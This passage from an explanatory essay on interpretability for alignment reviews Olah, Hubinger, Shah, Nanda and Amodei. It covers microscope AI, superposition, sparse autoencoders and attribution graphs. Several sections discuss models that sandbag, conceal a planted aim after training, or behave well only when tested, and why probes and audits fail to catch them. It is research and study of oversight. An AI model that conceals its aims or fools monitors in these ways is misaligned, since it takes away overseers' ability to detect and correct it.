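Shah made a related argument on the Future of Life Institute podcast in April 2019, and his version applies even if nobody connects the tool to the training program. Developers might check a system, find that it makes decisions for bad reasons, fix it, and repeat until the tool detects no flaws. For example, the system might begin with 20 flaws, 15 of which the tool can detect. If every repair works, five flaws remain when the tool detects none. If three of the repairs only changed the flaws so that the tool no longer detects them, eight remain,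 and the tool still detects none.

The history of the system therefore matters as much as the last result. A system that passes its first inspection may well be sound, but if it passes only after 15 repairs, the process that produced it evidently creates many flaws, and there is no reason to think inspection revealed all of them. Shah said he would be pretty pessimistic about a system in which interpretability had found 10 or 20 errors. Olah's plan of discarding a flawed system and training another is safer in this respect, as long as the new training doesn't reward good inspection results. Developers could also reserve one tool for the final check and never use it to guide repairs, although this helps only if it detects flaws that the other tools miss.

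The auditing experiments include a rough parallel. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their replica not to admit its aim, the admissions almost disappeared, but the model kept exploiting the supposed faults. This shows that a warning sign can vanish while the problem remains. It doesn't show how often that would happen to developers trying to fix a model through an interpretability tool, because Sheshadri and colleagues wanted the model to conceal its aim and trained on its words rather than its activations.

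### Microscopes instead of agents

The last of the four routes is to avoid building some dangerous systems. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, which act in the world. Olah suggested training a network only to predict data, then using interpretability to read out what it had learned. People would decide what to do with that knowledge. His colleague Nick Cammarata named this microscope AI. Hubinger explains it with the example of Google Translate. Instead of translations, a microscope version would give users the knowledge of languages that the network had learned in order to translate.

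Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. An agent can act immediately on what it has learned, while a microscope's users must first find and understand the knowledge. He thought microscopes might still be practical if the whole field changed direction, or if one group of developers was so far ahead that it could accept being slower. The field did not change direction, and Anthropic now uses agents in its own research. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, noted separately that nobody had shown that training a very capable predictor is itself safe.

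People might learn something from a microscope even if it didn't replace agents. Filan proposed the board game Go as a test, because programs had become much stronger than any human. Players had learned a good deal from the programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. But as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a program.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later reported a more encouraging result from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They chose positions that illustrated each concept and showed four grandmasters how AlphaZero would play them. The grandmasters then got better at solving other positions of the same kind. Four players is a small sample, but they were among the best in the world, so the program probably had something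 to teach them. Amodei sees similar promise in biology, where networks predict DNA and protein sequences well but haven't given scientists much insight. He says recent papers have begun to explain the patterns these networks use. Microscope AI therefore works on a small scale as a way of doing science, but it has had little effect as an alternative to building agents.

### Can the tools catch a deceptive model?

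In his review, Shah guessed that interpretability tools probably could not deal with a model that was already deceptive, because the model could work out how to fool them. He also guessed that they might help prevent deception from arising, which he hoped was easier.

Recent work mostly supports the pessimistic guess. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looking for models that deliberately underperformed classified only one of five correctly, and two of five when they could also train the models. Their tools included probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The probes showed promise, but the auditors had trouble interpreting and calibrating them, and did not trust them. In its description of its auditing game on sandbagging, the UK's AI Security Institute likewise calls probes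 and sparse autoencoders useful but fragile.

An invented example shows why calibration is difficult. Suppose that on general-knowledge questions, honest answers score between 0 and 4 on a probe and lies score between 6 and 10, so the auditors flag any answer above 5. They then use the probe on programming tasks, where the scores run from 3 to 7. The model may be lying in some of its answers, or programming may produce different scores. To find out, the auditors would need known lies about programming, but a reliable way to get those would make the probe largely unnecessary.

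In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) gives this lack of known answers as one reason to doubt that any current approach will produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. The tools also make errors, and it is hard to prove that a model contains no deception, since a search that finds nothing may have missed it. Testing behaviour from outside can also fail, because a clever enough system could behave well whenever it was tested. Nanda concludes that interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several.

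Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 20% of deceptive models and their failures are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If both checks miss the same models, 20% still get through. Interpretability is valuable alongside behavioural tests because it relies on different evidence, even if that evidence isn't better.

Amodei is more hopeful. He argues that behaviour is especially poor evidence of deceit, and compares behavioural tests for it to asking people whether they are terrorists. In the long term, he wants a "brain scan" that would be very likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims for it to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces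 suggest. Nanda originally wrote his post against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, which he used to believe, and later added a note that Amodei's essay does not go that far. But the AuditBench results are a poor sign for the 2027 goal. Less than a year before that date, the best tools found just over half of the planted behaviours, and they weren't interpretability tools.

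There is much less evidence on whether interpretability could stop deception from arising. Hubinger suggested comparing the concepts a model uses at different points in training, so that overseers could see a bad aim as it formed. Activation atlases do not allow such comparisons. The later auditing games did not test the idea, because the auditors in each game received a finished model.

One measurement from AuditBench suggests that it helps to look for flaws early, because they can be much easier to find before a model is trained to conceal them. Before Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models this training, those that had learned their behaviour from documents revealed it in about 51% of responses to test questions. After the most effective concealment training, the figure was about 2%. At the earlier stage, though, asking the model was often enough to find the flaw without looking inside.

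## How did this work become mechanistic interpretability, and how far has that got?

Carter and colleagues compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet and an activation atlas to a list of common words. Letters make up every English word, but the list teaches a learner more about English. They acknowledged that the atlas doesn't show how the network combines earlier features into later ones. It may have a region for cars, for example, without showing which earlier features InceptionV1 combined to recognise one.

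### Reading the weights between features

A year after the atlas, Olah's team at OpenAI studied InceptionV1's weights to see how its neurons work together. They could do this because feature visualization had given them a good guess at what many of the neurons respond to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three claims, which it presents as speculative. The first is that networks are made of features that people can understand, each corresponding to one neuron or a weighted combination of neurons. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

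One circuit in InceptionV1 recognises dogs' heads. It has two mirrored pathways that run over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Negative weights between the pathways let each suppress the other. Later neurons receive positive weights from both, so they respond to a head facing either way.

To illustrate the suppression with invented numbers, suppose a photograph gives the left pathway 3 units of evidence and the right pathway 1. Each subtracts the other's evidence and outputs zero if the result is negative, which leaves 2 and 0, and the final neuron adds these to get 2. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts might give both pathways 2 units, which would cancel out, so the final neuron would output 0. A network that merely counted dog parts would respond to the jumble. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network had learned the more sophisticated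 method, though they noted that some dog parts also influence the head detectors by more direct routes.

Their best evidence comes from a simpler circuit that detects curves. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a small grid, and the positive weights lie along a curve of the same orientation. The researchers set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, based on their understanding of it, and the result behaved much like the original. This is a stricter test than asking whether a picture looks like a curve, because a detector built from a wrong account of the circuit would probably have failed.

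The evidence for universality was much weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns in several image networks. These are simple features from early layers, so they are weak evidence about whether networks also share more complex ones. If networks don't share complex features, researchers will have to study each new model from scratch.

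### From circuits to source code

This approach became known as mechanistic interpretability, a name usually credited to Olah. He explained its aim in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, by comparing networks with ordinary software. Programmers start with a goal, write source code and compile it into a binary that a computer can run. Training goes straight from the goal to the finished weights, without any source code. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work backwards from the weights to something people can read.

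In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger calls this reverse compilation. Olah thought the resulting code could be both understandable and faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. When Wei Dai asked in the comments what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original without affecting final accuracy. Researchers could round weights or delete those that made no difference, but a readable approximation would not be enough.

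For example, if a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly, its readable version should also label 700 correctly. A version that scored 650 might still be useful, but nobody would know what the unexplained part of the classifier did. Even Goh's standard is weaker than some alignment researchers would want, because a replacement could match the original's average accuracy without reproducing a rare failure.

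Daniel Filan doubted that the method would scale, because it relied on people inspecting neurons and weights by hand. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and said they had only begun to understand one image model.

### Do more capable models become easier to interpret?

Olah hoped that larger models could still be understood, because he conjectured that interpretability first falls as models grow, then rises until about human level, and then falls again. A linear regression is easy to interpret because it has few coefficients. A somewhat larger model lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs, so it relies on confused substitutes. More capable models have clearer concepts. Beyond human level, the concepts stay clear but become alien to us. Olah's evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1 seemed more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and less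 accurate classifier.

A 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues is directly relevant to the rising part of this curve. It covered nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and ImageNet accuracies from about 60% to 85%. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and tested whether people could predict which photographs would activate those units. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, though they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, the oldest. With feature visualizations as references, scores tended to be lower for more accurate networks.

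The small differences between networks are unreliable, because answering by elimination helps more on some networks than on others. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but Colin and colleagues found that the order reverses when each score is compared with a baseline, the score people achieved with uninformative references. ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own. Still, a large rise in interpretability should have been visible, and the scores didn't show one.

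Olah could also reply that the study tested single neurons, whereas his conjecture is about concepts, which a network may spread over many neurons. Colin and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by testing combinations of neurons that a sparse autoencoder had found. They compared two vision transformers trained on labelled photographs with four general-purpose foundation models. In the clicking task, where guessing scores 50, the larger label-trained model scored 86, while the four foundation models, all about the same size as it, scored between 71 and 80.

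The foundation models were also the more accurate classifiers, so this result counts against the conjecture. Across all six models, interpretability had no significant correlation with performance on any of three visual tasks, but six models are too few to rule out a correlation. A better predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a feature's activations were in one part of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored about 80, while its predecessor DINOv2 scored 71. Training methods may therefore affect interpretability more than capability does.

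Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed superhuman features that people cannot easily understand, which would fit the falling part of Olah's curve. But DINOv3 fits this explanation poorly, because it is one of the most capable of the six models. So far, tests on image models have given the conjecture little support, and neither study tested language models.

### Three features in two dimensions

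Polysemantic neurons were a more immediate obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

*Zoom In* includes a circuit that shows how such neurons arise. One InceptionV1 neuron detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this clean signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which one is present.

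In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues reproduced the effect in tiny networks trained on invented data whose features they knew. Each network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and is trained to recover x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants.

With three features and two numbers to store them in, the network can give each feature an arrow in the plane, with the arrows 120° apart:

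(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The model stores several features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum, h, with that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, h is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With b at zero, ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving the correct output of 1, 0 and 0.

If the first two features are present together, the network recovers both at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and it recovers nothing. This matters little when features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. When features are common, they appear together so often that the network does better to store two properly and drop the third.

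Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks make this trade. Given five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were common. When the features were rare and equally important, it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Each of the two stored numbers then responded to several unrelated features, much like a polysemantic neuron. These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

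### How a sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition

One response would be to train networks without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this at Anthropic and concluded that it would not work, because a neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. In their example, a network has a single on-off neuron and must handle four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words and its loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training pushes the neuron toward having two meanings.

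They turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which leave the original network alone and translate its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of a feature, and each fᵢ, which cannot be negative, is the strength of that feature in this input. The dictionary usually has many more features than the network has neurons. Training adjusts it to minimize

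‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, scaled by λ, that discourages using many features at once.

The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. With the three arrows as the dictionary, strengths of (1, 0, 0) reproduce the activation (1, 0). So do strengths of (2, 1, 1), because the three arrows sum to zero. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate the feature. Using only the first feature, at strength f, gives a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2 instead of f = 1.

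Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one set of 4,096 features closely. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable, unlike the typical neuron. This partly answered Filan's worry about scale, because a program now found the features, but people still had to interpret them.

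Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder had worked. Low reconstruction error and few active features do not prove that the dictionary contains the units the network uses. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

### How faithful are attribution graphs?

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how the network computed them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues combined learned features with the earlier idea of circuits. Olah, who had moved to Anthropic, was one of the researchers.

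A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its layers contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks of ordinary neurons, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict each neuron block's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives. The transcoder uses a few active features at a time, and each feature can contribute to all later layers. The largest version had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

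Replacing the neuron blocks with the transcoder creates a replacement model, so Goh's standard applies almost directly. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the original's accuracy on them was 100% and the replacement's was 50%. The drop in accuracy would probably be smaller over ordinary text, which includes the easy tokens the test left out, but any drop fails Goh's standard. The replacement also keeps the original attention layers, so even a perfect score would not have made the whole model readable.

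To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model's errors on that prompt. They hold the attention patterns at the original model's values and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If the features produce 7 where the original produced 10, the researchers add an error term of 3. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the features don't explain the 3, and it could be wrong for any other prompt.

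An attribution graph shows how features in the repaired model influence one another. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight linking it to the second. This is much the same calculation as in *Building Blocks*, but the researchers freeze the nonlinear parts, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input, even across several layers.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph's three main paths, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these activate features for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method does not explain.

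A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least important parts. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and other nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The exact match on one prompt does not prove that the original model computes its answer in the same way. To check, Ameisen and colleagues altered features inside the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. They generally agreed in direction and pattern, with some deviations. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about single prompts, and the experiments are a reasonable way to test them. The graphs still fall far short of source code, which would describe what the model does on every prompt.

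### Should researchers still try to reverse-engineer whole models?

In 2025 Nanda moved his Google DeepMind team away from this aim to an approach he called pragmatic, because it starts from a practical problem and uses the simplest method that works. He did so partly out of disappointment with sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 the team reported that ordinary linear probes recognised harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, including requests unlike those in the training data.

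The comparison with linear probes is a fair test of a monitoring tool, but it favours probes, which need labelled examples of something people already know to look for. An autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to check, because it needs no labels. The replicated auditing game offers a little support for this.

Defenders of reverse engineering can cite the methods' progress. In 2020, Olah's team was tracing circuits by hand in an image classifier, and by 2025 a successor team was tracing them in a commercial language model. In 2019, Olah expected critics to accept the progress on image models but say that the approach would fail on language models or very large models. He thought this concern was reasonable, but pointed out that in 2013 many people had considered image models impossible to understand. Amodei makes a similar point about the long-held view that neural networks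 were inscrutable black boxes, and credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to understand them.

The two camps also judge success differently. *Zoom In* proposed treating interpretability as a natural science, in which a claim about a circuit succeeds if it correctly predicts what happens when someone edits the weights. Attribution graphs have done fairly well by that measure. Nanda's team asks whether a method beats simpler ones at a useful task, and sparse autoencoders have often failed that test. Both assessments can be right, because a true description of part of a model may have little practical use.

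For alignment, the choice depends on what researchers want to establish. Partial methods can find a dangerous aim, and there is little reason to prefer a graph if a linear probe finds it with less effort. Showing that a model has no dangerous aim is much harder, because the aim could lie in whatever the explanation leaves out. That would require a standard close to Goh's or stricter, and the best published replacement for even a small language model falls well short of it.
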